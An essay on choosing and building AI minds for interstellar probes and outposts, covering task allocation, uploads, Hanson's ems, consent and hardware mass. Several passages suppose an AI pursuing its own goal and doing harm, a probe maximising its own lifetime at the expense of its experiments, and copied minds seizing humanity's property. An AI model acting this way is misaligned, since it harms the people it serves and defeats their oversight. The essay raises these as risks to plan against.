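There are six ways to send one probe to each star. The best sends the Explorer to A, the Philosopher to B and the Ambassador to C, for an expected 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.1 successes. The Explorer goes to A even though the other two would do better there. Swapping the Explorer and the Philosopher would gain 0.1 at A but lose 0.4 at B, reducing the total to 1.8.

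Economists call this reasoning comparative advantage. In David Ricardo's 1817 example, Portugal can make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, but both countries gain if Portugal concentrates on wine and England on cloth. Like England, the Explorer is worse than the others at everything, but it is only slightly worse at A.

Roboticists call this problem task allocation. Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić classified its forms in 2004. The example above belongs to the simplest, in which each robot does one task, each task needs one robot, and the planner makes all the assignments at once. Twenty probes can be assigned to twenty stars in about 2.4 billion billion ways, but the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best assignment in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of the number of probes. The problem becomes much harder when each robot has a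 queue of jobs, because no known method always finds the best schedule quickly for large cases. A Founder with many machines and many parts to make would face that difficulty every day.

Probes on their way to different stars also can't swap tasks, as warehouse robots can when one breaks down or a new order comes in. If telescopes find signs of life at A ten years after launch, the Philosopher heading for B can't be sent there instead. A planner should therefore check how much the best assignment depends on the guesses behind it. In this example, it doesn't depend on them much. If success is equally valuable at B and C, sending the Philosopher to A is worthwhile only if success at A is more than four times as valuable.

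### What is scarce when minds can be copied

The example limits the planner to one probe of each type. But a software mind can be copied, and three Ambassadors would achieve an expected 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.2 successes. If copying uses no resources, the best plan leaves out the Explorer.

In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, Hein (2016) classified probes by how their minds work: specialised programs, emulated human brains, general AIs built from scratch, and "hive minds" of many cooperating or competing agents. He noted that if intelligence depends on a particular body or on the structure of the hardware, copying the program will not copy the mind. Today's AI models are evidence against such dependence, because a company can run the same model on thousands of machines at once and get the same abilities from each.

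If minds are easy to copy, the obvious remaining grounds for choosing which one to send are mass, power, risk and trust. Mass and power matter if a better mind needs a bigger craft. Suppose an Ambassador's craft costs three times as much as an Explorer's. Two Explorers sent to A have a 96 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 90 per cent for one Ambassador, and they cost a third less. *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions* (Ellery, 2023) describes proposals that take this idea much further by launching millions of cheap, tiny craft and accepting heavy losses.

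But the 96 per cent figure assumes that the two Explorers fail independently. That is reasonable for a danger like a stray dust grain, but not for mistakes, because two copies of one mind will probably misread the same rock in the same way. By the same arithmetic, twelve Explorers at C would have a 72 per cent chance of success, slightly better than one Ambassador. But the Explorer fails at C mainly because it can't hold a conversation, and sending more of them doesn't change that.

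Experts' estimates of the mass needed to carry a mind vary too widely to help much in choosing which mind to send. Özkural (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Simulation Probes for Interstellar Expeditions*, allowed one kilogram for a computer that could simulate a hundred people, while Hein and Baxter expected a probe with the computing power of one human brain to weigh hundreds of tons. If Özkural is right, a planner might as well put the best available mind on every craft.

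Goertzel proposed a second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, which divides an agent's achievements by the computing they require. Legg and Hutter saw no need for this, because people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that their measure gives two agents that act identically the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computing.

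A planner who ignores how much computing each probe needs will send an Ambassador everywhere. Dividing each probe's score by the computing it needs can favor sending an Explorer to C, even though it will almost certainly fail there. If the Explorer needs a fiftieth of the Ambassador's computing, it scores 0.1 per unit of computing at C, against 0.014 for the Ambassador. A planner does better to fix a computing budget and then look for the plan with the most expected successes.

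Even when copying a mind takes no resources, the risk of a more capable mind doing harm can be a reason to send an Explorer. Suppose that an Ambassador has a 1 per cent chance of pursuing a goal of its own and doing enough harm to cancel the good of twenty successful missions. The expected loss is 0.2 successes, which is more than the Ambassador's advantage of 0.1 over the Explorer at A but less than its advantage of 0.6 at C. A less capable mind isn't always safer, though. An Explorer that doesn't recognise a signal as a warning could get into a conflict that an Ambassador would avoid.

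Trust depends on what the makers know about a mind, and The Planetary Report gives the difficulty of trusting AI methods as one reason AI doesn't yet command missions. Özkural's solution is a "semi-autonomous" agent whose makers limit the energy, time and region of space it may use, rank its goals by importance, and avoid goals with no upper limit. A probe told to maximise its own lifetime, for example, might stop doing experiments to save power. These precautions are sensible, but his own example of a goal, maximising the information sent back to Earth, has no obvious upper limit either. He also forbids interfering with any intelligent beings, but hopes the probe might learn their language and ask them questions. Somebody would have to decide before launch whether this counts as interference.

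Whether mass and power matter depends on whose estimates are right, but risk and trust matter on any estimate. Variety matters too, because when every craft can carry a copy of the best mind, a second good mind that makes different mistakes is worth more than another copy.

### One generalist or a team of specialists

A craft could also carry several minds. In Özkural's simplest design, narrow AIs run each part of the mission, like the desks in a mission control room, and a general AI manages them without knowing the details of their work. A more ambitious design has a single mind with the equivalent of a university degree in every relevant field. He also describes a superhuman "starfleet captain" and a virtual crew of a hundred brain simulations. The crew could draw on human experience to judge what people at home would want.

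Hein and Baxter argue that most missions don't need general intelligence, since each consists of specific tasks that narrow AI could in principle do. They make an exception for tasks that require general abilities, such as the Founder's. The argument is convincing for the tasks on the list, but it doesn't account for tasks that nobody listed.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. The Founder has nine tasks in the table, and all of them have to succeed. If a team of specialists succeeds at each task 99 per cent of the time, it completes the mission 91 per cent of the time. A generalist that succeeds at each task 97 per cent of the time completes the mission only 76 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of missions also involve a tenth task that no specialist can do, but that the generalist handles as well as the others, the team's chance falls to 64 per cent and the generalist's to 75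 per cent. Their chances are equal when about one mission in six includes such a task.

On these numbers, a team is the better choice for a well-surveyed system and a generalist for a little-known one. A team is also easier to test, because engineers can check each specialist separately. A fault in one specialist needn't disable the others. A generalist managing a team of specialists, as in Özkural's simplest design, could provide much of the benefit of both. The generalist would need to recognise when a problem falls outside every specialist's field and have enough ability to do something about it.

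### How the types compare with the AI of 2026

In 2018 Hein and Baxter cited estimates that artificial general intelligence would arrive around the middle of the century. That same month, Özkural expected human-level AI by 2030. Progress since then has been closer to Özkural's forecast, though very uneven across the four types.

The Explorer is the closest to what AI can already do. Perseverance steers itself around hazards and adjusts its own schedule, and AI has become very good at carrying out strategies that people already know. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that, in January 2026, improved code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, by more than 15 per cent over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task found the strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The same article contrasts this with a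 deeper human invention, a training method called Muon that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21 per cent.

Nobody has shown that an AI can look after a craft for a century. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes measurements by METR, which tests AI systems. In 2022 the best model could do tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and by May 2026 the figure was about 12 hours. These times measure how hard the tasks are, so they are weak evidence of how long an AI can run unattended. They are also for tasks that the AI completes half the time, and that success rate is too low for a craft that has only one chance to brake.

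The evidence for the Philosopher is mixed. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI has since proved results that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. But in mathematics people have usually posed the question already, and a computer can check the answer.

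AI has done worse at open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made progress in many evaluations on AI research tasks where success is easy to verify. In its own two case studies, which were more open-ended, agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

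These case studies concern AI research, and a Philosopher would be studying planets, so its record might be better or worse. Its mistakes would be harder to catch, because nobody else could check a rock at another star, whereas another laboratory at home can repeat an experiment within months.

A Founder must be able to do both science and construction, and machines are further behind in construction. No machine has yet built a structure on another world from material it found there.

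AI's progress with human language may not prepare it for the Ambassador's role. Models now converse fluently with people and translate between human languages, which Hein and Baxter considered well beyond the chatbots of 2018. But they learned to do this from enormous amounts of human writing, and an alien message would come with no translated examples, from creatures that may share none of our senses. Ellery judged in 2023 that AI could not support contact with living aliens, because it doesn't reason about values as people do. For example, people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A designer could easily copy this by multiplying losses by two, but it is much harder to specify what would count as a loss when dealing with aliens.

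### Ellery's doubts and tests before launch

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has reviewed AI methods for interstellar missions in the journal *Progress in Aerospace Sciences*. According to Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?*, he thinks existing AI can mostly handle navigation and control during the cruise, but exploring the destination requires nearly human abilities. A craft that has to work for a century must also repair itself, so its mind needs further abilities.

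Ellery sees complementary weaknesses in the two main traditions of AI. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules, so people can follow its reasoning, but it fails in situations the rules don't cover. Neural networks learn from examples and can adapt, but they need a lot of data, and even their makers struggle to explain what they do. He favours hybrids such as the knowledge-based neural network, in which engineers translate a set of rules into the network's starting connections, train it on new data, and then extract a revised set of rules. The original rules help when data are scarce. Ellery also thinks they keep later learning within bounds, but this is less certain because training can greatly change the starting connections.

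Ellery concludes that, unless AI overcomes these problems, no mission beyond a rapid flyby is likely to succeed. His objection that neural networks can't learn from single examples is out of date, because large language models can now often pick up a new rule from one or two examples in their instructions. Work on mathematical proof supports his preference for hybrids. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved Olympiad problems in 2024, pairs a neural network that looks for proofs with Lean, a symbolic program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. On a distant planet there would be no equivalent of Lean for most questions, so the probe would have to check its ideas by experiment. Ellery's point about data still stands, because nobody has any from the surface of a planet around another star.

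That shortage also limits what tests can show. Hein and Baxter consider testing before launch mandatory and propose a test for each task in their table. A Philosopher would do original research within the solar system. A Founder would mine asteroids and build habitats on the Moon or Mars. For the Ambassador, one AI would invent languages as hard as possible to translate, and another would try to decode them. The Ambassador would also practise communicating with other species on Earth. The outer solar system would be the best testing ground, because signals take hours to get there and people can't easily intervene.

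In *Hybrid Symbolic-Neural Approaches to Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Missions*, Ellery argues that training on solar-system missions won't prepare an AI for other systems, and says his group has had similar problems moving networks from one task to another. Engineers could measure the problem by training an AI on some worlds, such as Mars and Europa, and testing it on another, such as Titan. A large drop in performance would confirm his fear, while a small one would be encouraging but inconclusive, because these worlds all formed around the same star.

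To be 95 per cent confident that a probe fails less than 1 per cent of the time, engineers would also need about 300 independent trials without a failure. The solar system doesn't have 300 well-studied and distinct environments, so most of the trials would have to be simulations, which may leave out whatever makes another star system surprising. Engineers also have no quick way to learn how a mind behaves after a century alone. They can feed it a century of simulated events in a few months, but hardware aged that fast may not fail in the same ways as hardware that has run for a century.

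### Whether an Ambassador can prove an alien mind safe

An Ambassador may also meet a mind much more capable than itself, since any alien AI probably had a long head start. Hein and Baxter argue that an Ambassador could never prove such a mind safe, even if it could read the alien's entire program.

The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It says that if a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of X in this system, then X is true", then it can prove X itself. A consistent system can't prove "0 = 1", so it also can't prove "if there is a proof of 0 = 1 in this system, then 0 = 1 is true". A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove that all its proofs are trustworthy.

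Hein and Baxter take X to be "the alien program is safe" and treat the Ambassador as a machine that searches for proofs. If the Ambassador could prove "if I find a proof that the alien program is safe, then it is safe", it could also prove that the program is safe. They hold that it can't prove the program is safe, because its powers of deduction are weaker than the alien's. They conclude that the Ambassador can't guarantee that the alien will react safely, whatever the Ambassador does.

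This argument depends entirely on the claim that a weaker mind can't prove a stronger one safe. That claim doesn't come from Löb's theorem, which is about a system's trust in its own proofs and not about two different minds. The claim is also false as a general rule. A program might play chess far better than any human, yet a short inspection could show that it can output only legal chess moves. A weak mind can also check a proof that a stronger one supplies. Lean couldn't have found AlphaProof's Olympiad proofs on its own, but it could check every one of them. An alien that wanted the Ambassador's trust might likewise be able to provide a proof about its own program.

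Hein and Baxter get better support from a different theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. It shows that no method can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So there can be no universal safety test. But the theorem applies to simple aliens as much as to brilliant ones, and it doesn't rule out the Ambassador proving that a particular program is safe.

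The practical obstacles are more serious than the logical ones. The Ambassador couldn't know whether the program it received was the one the aliens were running. It would also need a precise definition of "safe" that covered everything an advanced civilisation might do. And a proof about software wouldn't cover the weapons connected to it. Hein and Baxter are therefore right that an Ambassador can't rely on a proof, even though their argument from Löb's theorem fails.

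Hein and Baxter also argue that the meeting is unlikely to be cooperative. They reason that the probe and the alien are unlikely to share goals, given all the goals that minds could have, and they treat an encounter between agents with different goals as a competition. In game theory, though, two players are in pure competition only if one's gain is always the other's loss. A probe that wanted to learn about the local planets and an alien that wanted to hear about Earth would have different goals, and both could gain from a conversation. Hein and Baxter allow that empathy could prevent harm even between minds with different values.

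Without a proof of safety, the Ambassador can still limit what it reveals. It can stay silent while it listens, or approach from a misleading direction. Hein and Baxter suggest it could withdraw or even destroy itself if the aliens are hostile. It can't keep Earth's location entirely secret if it has to report home, because it must know where to point its transmitter, and the aliens may be watching where it points.

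## Dividing the work between robots and humanlike minds

Every outpost will need digging, building and repairs, and some mind will have to decide what the work is for. Planners could give each job to a robot with narrow control software, a general AI that doesn't resemble a human mind, an upload, or a living person. Nobody has an outpost to study, so the case for each rests on argument, a little physics, and experience with brains, children and machines on Earth.

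### The jobs of an outpost

The table lists the main thing each kind of worker could bring to each job.

| Job | Robot with narrow control | Nonhuman general AI | Upload | Living person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Reacts in milliseconds | Changes the plan when the ore is unfamiliar | A miner's experience | – |
| Repair | Swaps standard parts | Traces faults nobody foresaw | Years of practice with tools | Skilled hands |
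| Design | Refines a known part | Tests thousands of designs in simulation | Remembers what people need | Can try out a habitat by living in it |
| Science | Repeats a measurement for centuries | Forms and tests hypotheses | A scientist's training | A scientist's training |
| Decisions of purpose | – | Forecasts more of the consequences | Has human values | Has human values and must live with the result |
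| Dealing with people or aliens | Sends fixed messages | Learns languages quickly | People may trust it as one of their own | Can offer company and touch |

Robots should do the digging. A jammed drill has to stop within a second or so, which a simple controller can manage. A person beside it would need life support and would see little that a camera would miss. Some repairs, such as swapping a standard part, also need only narrow abilities. But an unexplained loss of power might come from dust, a cracked wire or a design flaw, and finding the cause takes broader abilities.

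Either a general AI or an upload could do the design and scientific work. The AI may have learned from most of what people have written, while the upload has one person's education. The upload has an advantage if the outpost is meant for people, because it remembers being cold, bored or crowded.

Decisions about purpose require more than ability. Suppose the best source of water is a moon that may harbour microbes. A capable AI can forecast what mining would do to them, but no forecast can determine how much they matter. People at home might insist on deciding this themselves, even if it means waiting 20 years. If they won't wait, they may prefer a less intelligent mind that shares their values to a brilliant one that might not.

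An upload has no such advantage with aliens, who would find it as foreign as any other machine. It would also be a security risk, because captors could search its memories for a detailed account of Earth.

### One mind near the star, or many minds

Hein and Baxter describe two ways to divide computing between a main craft and its sub-probes. In the central layout, one large mind on the main craft does the difficult computing and directs simple sub-probes. In the distributed layout, each sub-probe has about as much computing power as the main craft. They expect the central layout to be more efficient but riskier, because losing the main craft would leave the sub-probes without direction.

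A large mind belongs near the star because it needs so much power. Hein and Baxter's design for a mind with the computing power of a human brain uses 100 megawatts, which takes 100 tons of solar cells and 100 tons of radiators to get rid of the heat. Suppose the mind orbits a star like the Sun at three-tenths of Earth's distance from the Sun, and a mine is ten times farther out. Sunlight is a hundred times weaker at the mine, so a mind there would need a hundred times the area of solar cells.

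The drawback is that a question from the mine takes about 25 minutes to reach the mind, and the answer takes another 25 to come back. The mind can still choose where to dig next month, but it can't react in time to catch a falling girder. The robots therefore need at least as much independence as Mars rovers, which work under a similar delay but have never had to take apart and repair another machine.

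Faster minds suffer more from delay. In *The Age of Em* (2016), an economist's forecast of a world full of uploads, or "ems" (short for emulations), Robin Hanson considers ems that run a thousand times faster than a person. To such an em, the 50-minute exchange with the mine would feel like 35 days. Hanson calculates that these ems could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their computers were within 15 kilometres of each other, because a person reacts in about a tenth of a second, and in a thousandth of that time light can travel 15 kilometres and back. He also thinks the natural body for such an em would be about a millimetre tall. A fast mind would therefore make a good designer, but it would have to slow down a great deal to operate a crane comfortably.

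Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) builds a society around this difference. Its software citizens live in virtual cities and can think hundreds of times faster than biological humans. Other software minds, the gleisners, live in robot bodies and keep to the pace of the physical world. An outpost could copy this arrangement, with fast minds planning and slower, embodied ones doing the physical work. The novel is a useful model because it separates how a mind runs from what body it has, but as fiction it is not evidence that either group could exist.

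Spreading the thinking across many bodies protects an outpost only if each body can manage alone. Suppose that any computer has a 20 per cent chance of failing before the outpost can replace it. One central mind then has a 20 per cent chance of being lost, while five complete minds that fail independently have only a 0.03 per cent chance of all being lost. But a single mind that runs in five pieces and needs every piece has a 67 per cent chance of failing. Pieces at opposite ends of the system would also have to wait most of an hour for answers from each other. In practice, a distributed outpost would be a community of separate minds, and they might disagree.

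The central layout suits a growing outpost better at first, because the distributed one needs a powerful processor for every new body. Hein and Baxter warn that making processors on site might be difficult. Suppose the craft brings 40 tons of computers, the figure in their design, and the outpost can't make more. A hundred robots could carry 400 kilograms of computer each, but ten thousand could carry only 4 kilograms each. With a central mind, the new robots need only basic controllers. A young outpost will therefore probably have to be mostly central. Adding a second complete mind in a different orbit would cut the chance of being left with no central mind from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, which may well justify the extra mass.

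### Carrying, sending or growing a humanlike mind

Planners who want a humanlike mind at the outpost could put an upload aboard before launch. According to Hein and Baxter, Frank Tipler considered how a fusion craft like Daedalus might carry such minds. An upload needs no food or air and could pause for the whole cruise.

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives counts of about 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, 140,000 in a fruit fly and 86 billion in a person. Researchers have had the worm's complete wiring diagram for nearly four decades and still can't emulate the animal faithfully. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) lists the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of computer hardware.

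Progress on mapping fly brains has caused some confusion about whether flies have been uploaded. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain, and by September 2026 enthusiasts were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the best-known demonstration admitted that its fly had overlearned a single song and barely used what it saw.

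A human upload requires a scan of one person's brain and a set of rules for how brain cells respond and change. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a scan would take about 16,000 microscopes a year and would destroy the brain. The rules are harder to estimate. Most current models hold the strength of every connection fixed, so they can't form memories, and according to the memo, such an emulation would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. It would be useless at an outpost, where a worker has to remember what broke last year. Running one upload at human speed would take an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the same memo. At 700 watts each, 20,000 of them would draw 14 megawatts.

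Once the outpost has built a receiver, a mind could arrive by signal. The memo puts the working state of an upload's connections at 3 to 5 petabytes, or 3 to 5 million gigabytes. Sending 4 petabytes would take a year at a billion bits per second and a thousand years at a million bits per second. A craft at 1 per cent of light speed would cover 10 light-years in the same thousand years, so a slow enough link removes the advantage of sending a mind at light speed.

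Hein and Baxter see a use for transmitting minds even where one is already on site. If AI at home improves during the flight, the outpost could download the newer version, and the local mind could send back a copy of itself with what it had learned. But a transmitted mind is easier to steal, because anyone with a receiver in the beam could record the signal. Hanson expects most ems to fear "mind theft", because a thief could enslave or torture the copy. Senders would have to encrypt the signal and hope nobody broke the code in the following centuries.

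Growing a living person could take much less information. A human genome fits in under a gigabyte, which the same billion-bit-per-second link could send in about six seconds. Hein and Baxter suggest that a machine at the outpost could print the DNA and put it into stem cells brought from home. An early machine that turns data into DNA already exists, but they call it extremely inefficient, and nobody has grown a person this way.

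A seedship could carry frozen embryos instead. Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012), in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, point out that such a craft can be slow because its purpose is to found a colony, not to return results within a scientist's career. Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, notes that the plan needs an artificial womb that can take an embryo to birth, which does not yet exist. He thinks such wombs may soon be used to help infertile couples, and that embryos might replace some of the adults in survival bunkers on Earth before anyone tried a voyage without adults. Edwards cites a baby born from an embryo frozen for 24 years, but a seedship travelling at a tenth of light speed would have to keep its embryos alive for at least a century to reach a star 10 light-years away.

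### Machines as the first parents

A seedship carrying embryos or genomes would have no human adults aboard to raise the babies they produced. Crowl and colleagues suggested androids as substitute parents, with bodies for physical contact and software that could hold a conversation. Hein and Baxter think this may be optimistic, because scientists don't fully understand what other people contribute to a child's development.

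Conversation is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2012. But a robot parent would also have to feed, hold and comfort an infant at all hours for years, and notice when something was wrong with a child who couldn't yet say so. It would have to do this for a whole group of children, with no doctor to call.

In the 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a sign language that no adult had taught them. Hein and Baxter discuss this case and call the group isolated, but the children were isolated only from an existing sign language. They met at schools, where adults looked after them, and most went home to hearing families who fed them, loved them and used gestures with them. The language became richer as younger children joined and learned from older ones. The case is good evidence that children who have company and care can invent a grammar, but it is almost no evidence about whether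 they would survive or stay sane without adults. Hein and Baxter also report the view of Ian Tattersall, a palaeoanthropologist, who expected a group of children with no adults to develop severe problems and die out.

Evidence from orphanages is closer to the seedship's problem. In Bucharest, Charles Nelson and colleagues ran a randomised trial that placed some young children from institutions in foster families and left others in institutional care. They reported in 2007 that the fostered children did better on intelligence tests, and that those who moved youngest gained the most. The children in the institutions had food and shelter but little individual attention. So a seedship would have to supply attention as well as food from the first months. The trial did not test whether attention from a machine would be enough.

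Children also need microbes. Hein and Baxter note that people carry many of them, perhaps picked up from other people, and that a seedship would have to supply them. Their ratio of ten thousand microbes to each human cell is far too high. Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated in 2016 that bacteria and human cells are about equally numerous. The children would need microbes at either ratio, but supplying them looks like one of the easier problems, because laboratories can freeze bacteria, and mice bred without any microbes survive, though their immune systems develop poorly.

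The hardest problem with machine parents may be testing them. An engineer who reads Centauri Dreams objected that nobody could ever do so ethically, because engineers improve their designs by learning from failures. Developers could test some of the robots' abilities by having them help in ordinary families, where a parent can step in. But testing the full arrangement, with no human adult within light-years, would put the children at risk. Another reader thought later generations could correct the mistakes once there were human adults to raise them. That may be true, but the first children would still be test subjects.

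If uploads existed, they could control the robot parents, which would at least give the children carers who remembered being children. The planners would still have to choose what the carers taught. Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to imprint a religion or a political creed on the first generation. All parents pass on values, but children on Earth eventually meet adults who disagree with their parents. Seedship children would meet such adults only if the planners sent carers with different views.

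### Hanson's copied workers

If uploads work at all, planners can copy them. Hanson's book gives the most detailed account of the consequences. He assumes that particular human brains can be emulated cheaply and applies ordinary economics. An employer trains one emulation, or "em", for a job and makes enough copies to fill every post. Hanson told Gizmodo that competition would push an em's wage down to about the cost of its hardware, plus an equal share of the training cost split among all the trained copies, plus a little extra.

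Copying is attractive for outposts because it spreads the time spent training one upload across many of them. If an upload spends 30 years learning to run a mine and a foundry, and copies of it go to a thousand outposts, that works out to about 11 days of training per outpost. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams that already work well together, so a remote crew would not have to learn to get along. He also describes "spurs", copies that an upload makes of itself for a short task, often about an hour long, and that end or retire afterwards. Using a spur cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody keeps what it learned.

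Hanson also assumes that minds become set in their ways, so that after a few centuries of experience an em can no longer compete with younger ones. This would be a problem on a long mission. An outpost could keep an archived copy of its engineer and restart it when the working one grew too rigid, but the restarted engineer would know only what it could read about the intervening centuries.

Much of the rest of the book doesn't apply to an outpost. The low wages Hanson predicts come from competition between huge numbers of ems, and an outpost with a crew of ten has no labour market. His ems also have little interest in space, because physical travel seems unbearably slow to a fast mind. They could pause for the journey, but he expects their era to last only a year or two, so it would end long before any expedition arrived.

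Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, argued in Econlib (2016) that employers would choose the most docile and hard-working people to copy, so ems would behave much less like ordinary humans than Hanson supposes. Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't motivate ems with pain. Hanson answers that employers today rarely use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well in skilled jobs. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard under threat of execution. In a second Econlib (2016) piece, he added that copying would make coercion easier. An owner could run a few dozen copies under terrible threats, find out how much they could do, and then demand as much from all the others.

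Hanson responds to the worry about slavery by arguing that slave owners gain little when uploads' wages barely cover their hardware. This argument is somewhat persuasive in a competitive economy, but much less so at an outpost, where uploads can't quit because the next employer is light-years away, and where no inspector could arrive for decades.

Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, questions whether copies would accept being ended when their task was done. Hanson thinks an em would regard the end of a spur as a few hours it had chosen not to remember. The em that carries on might well see it that way, but the spur would have to see its own end that way too, and people who agree with the view in the abstract may change their minds in their last few minutes.

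Running minds fast adds to the risk of conflict. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance would reach about 40 per cent in one human year, because so many generations would pass. Minds that fast would also live through thousands of years during a single exchange of messages with home. Running an outpost's minds slowly would reduce the risk that its aims change in that time.

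### Whether an outpost needs humanlike minds

In Hanson's scenario, uploads are valuable because they arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability. Instead, AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that uploads are unlikely to come before artificial general intelligence.

Hanson's fallback argument in Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen* is that old technologies often survive beside new ones, as walking has survived beside cars, and that they last longest when the work is varied. Mental work is extremely varied. He also argues that evolution integrated the brain's software unusually well, so software that engineers build from separate modules would take a very long time to match it at what brains do best. On this view, an outpost would always have some jobs that an upload did better.

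The point about variety is reasonable, but the one about modules is out of date. Today's leading AI models come from training one large network on a great range of material, not from combining separate modules, and they are general enough to write code, prove theorems and hold a conversation. An outpost also differs from an economy. In an economy, a worker needs only to be the cheapest at something, but a craft has a tight limit on mass, so an upload that was best at three rare tasks might not be worth carrying.

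None of the physical jobs requires a humanlike mind, and neither does design or science if general AI keeps improving. The remaining arguments for sending one concern trust and purpose. An upload of a known person comes with a lifetime's record of how that person behaves, which no new AI has. But the upload may not keep behaving that way, because a small error in the rule for how its neural connections change could gradually alter its personality, as long-term drug use might. The record also comes from a life among other people, so it gives little idea of how the same person would behave after a century with the same nine colleagues, or with power over every machine in a star system.

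Space enthusiasts disagree mostly about the purpose of expansion. Mindplex's *The elephant at Starbase* (2025) recounts an online debate that July on whether people should leave space expansion to AI. Tipler said they should. Most of the others, including Robert Zubrin, a longtime campaigner for settling Mars, insisted that living people must still play an essential part. If the aim is to gather resources, preserve knowledge or study planets, Tipler is probably right that machines will be enough. If the aim is for people to live among the stars, they have to go as residents, but that doesn't mean they should run operations such as mining.

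An outpost could begin with robots and a general AI, and humanlike minds could follow later by signal if anyone learns how to make them. The outpost would need a receiver, spare computing capacity and an AI that would hand over the decisions reserved for people. Planners who think human judgement is essential from the first day must either wait for uploading or find a way to send living adults.

### Consent on a one-way journey

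A person who agrees to have their upload sent on a mission is also agreeing on the upload's behalf. If a method existed that copied a mind without harming the original, two minds would remember agreeing, and one of them would wake at a distant star while the other stayed home. The volunteer's consent means little unless they would accept being either of them.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could have moral claims as strong as a human's, or stronger, and could multiply far faster than people. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), they hold that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without giving it. They also warn that consent may not be enough protection if somebody has engineered the AI to be willing, or has copied one unusually compliant individual to create an enormous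 workforce. Settling the galaxy could easily create such a workforce. If a thousand outposts each ran a thousand copies of one volunteer, that volunteer's consent would have to cover a million workers, and Caplan's argument suggests that the planners would have chosen the volunteer partly because it didn't complain.

Asking both the original and the copy for consent would help. The crew could wake each upload before launch, explain where it was going and let it refuse. If it refused, they would owe it something better than deletion, such as a place to run at home. An upload should also be able to change its mind later, since one that agreed to a job before launch might not agree to it after ten years of doing it.

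Software has an advantage over a living crew because its journey need not be one-way. An upload that wants to leave could send itself home at the speed of light if the outpost has a transmitter and somebody has promised to keep a computer ready. At a billion bits per second, each return would tie up the link for about a year. Until the transmitter exists, the upload could ask to be paused. Planners should tell volunteers plainly that the transmitter may never work, and that sending a copy home leaves another at the outpost unless that one agrees to stop.

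An all-AI crew avoids these duties only if the AIs have no interests of their own, and nobody yet knows how to show that they have none. Designers could make an AI that loved the work and never wished to leave, but Shulman and Bostrom's warning about engineered consent would apply to it at least as much as to an upload.

The duties are hardest to meet for people who don't exist at launch. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Jay Olson imagines a fundraiser for self-replicating probes that would rebuild human bodies and minds on countless worlds, with a copy of each donor installed as absolute ruler. Unlike the donor, the subjects would not have agreed to this. Parents on Earth also create children without asking them, and most people accept this because the children have a fair chance of a good life and can leave home as adults. A child of the seedship would have no other society to join, and no transmitter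 could send a living body back.

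## Building and flying the craft that carries a mind

An expedition carrying uploads, other AIs, or embryos and robot carers has to reach another star and stop there with its hardware still working. No spacecraft has done this. Physicists understand the speeds, heat and starlight involved very well, but every design for such a craft extrapolates far beyond present technology.

### What a brain-equivalent computer would weigh

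In 2016, Hein worked out a mass budget for an AI payload, which Hein and Baxter used again two years later. It starts from an estimate that a computer needs 10²⁰ operations per second to match a human brain. The MareNostrum supercomputer in Barcelona performed 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each kilogram of its mass. Hein assumed that computers would improve 100,000-fold by about 2050, to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per kilogram, so a computer that matched the brain would weigh 40 tons. Hein also assumed that this computer would draw 100 megawatts.

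| Part | Assumption | Mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per kilogram | 40 |
| Solar cells | 1 kilowatt of electricity per kilogram | 100 |
| Radiators | 1 kilowatt of heat per kilogram | 100 |
| Other systems | Half the mass of the computers | 20 |
| Total | | 260 |

This is the mass on arrival, so it excludes any fuel for the journey. The total depends heavily on the power figure, which Hein and Baxter say could be anything from 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts. The solar cells and radiators would together weigh 2 tons at 1 megawatt and 200,000 tons at 100 gigawatts.

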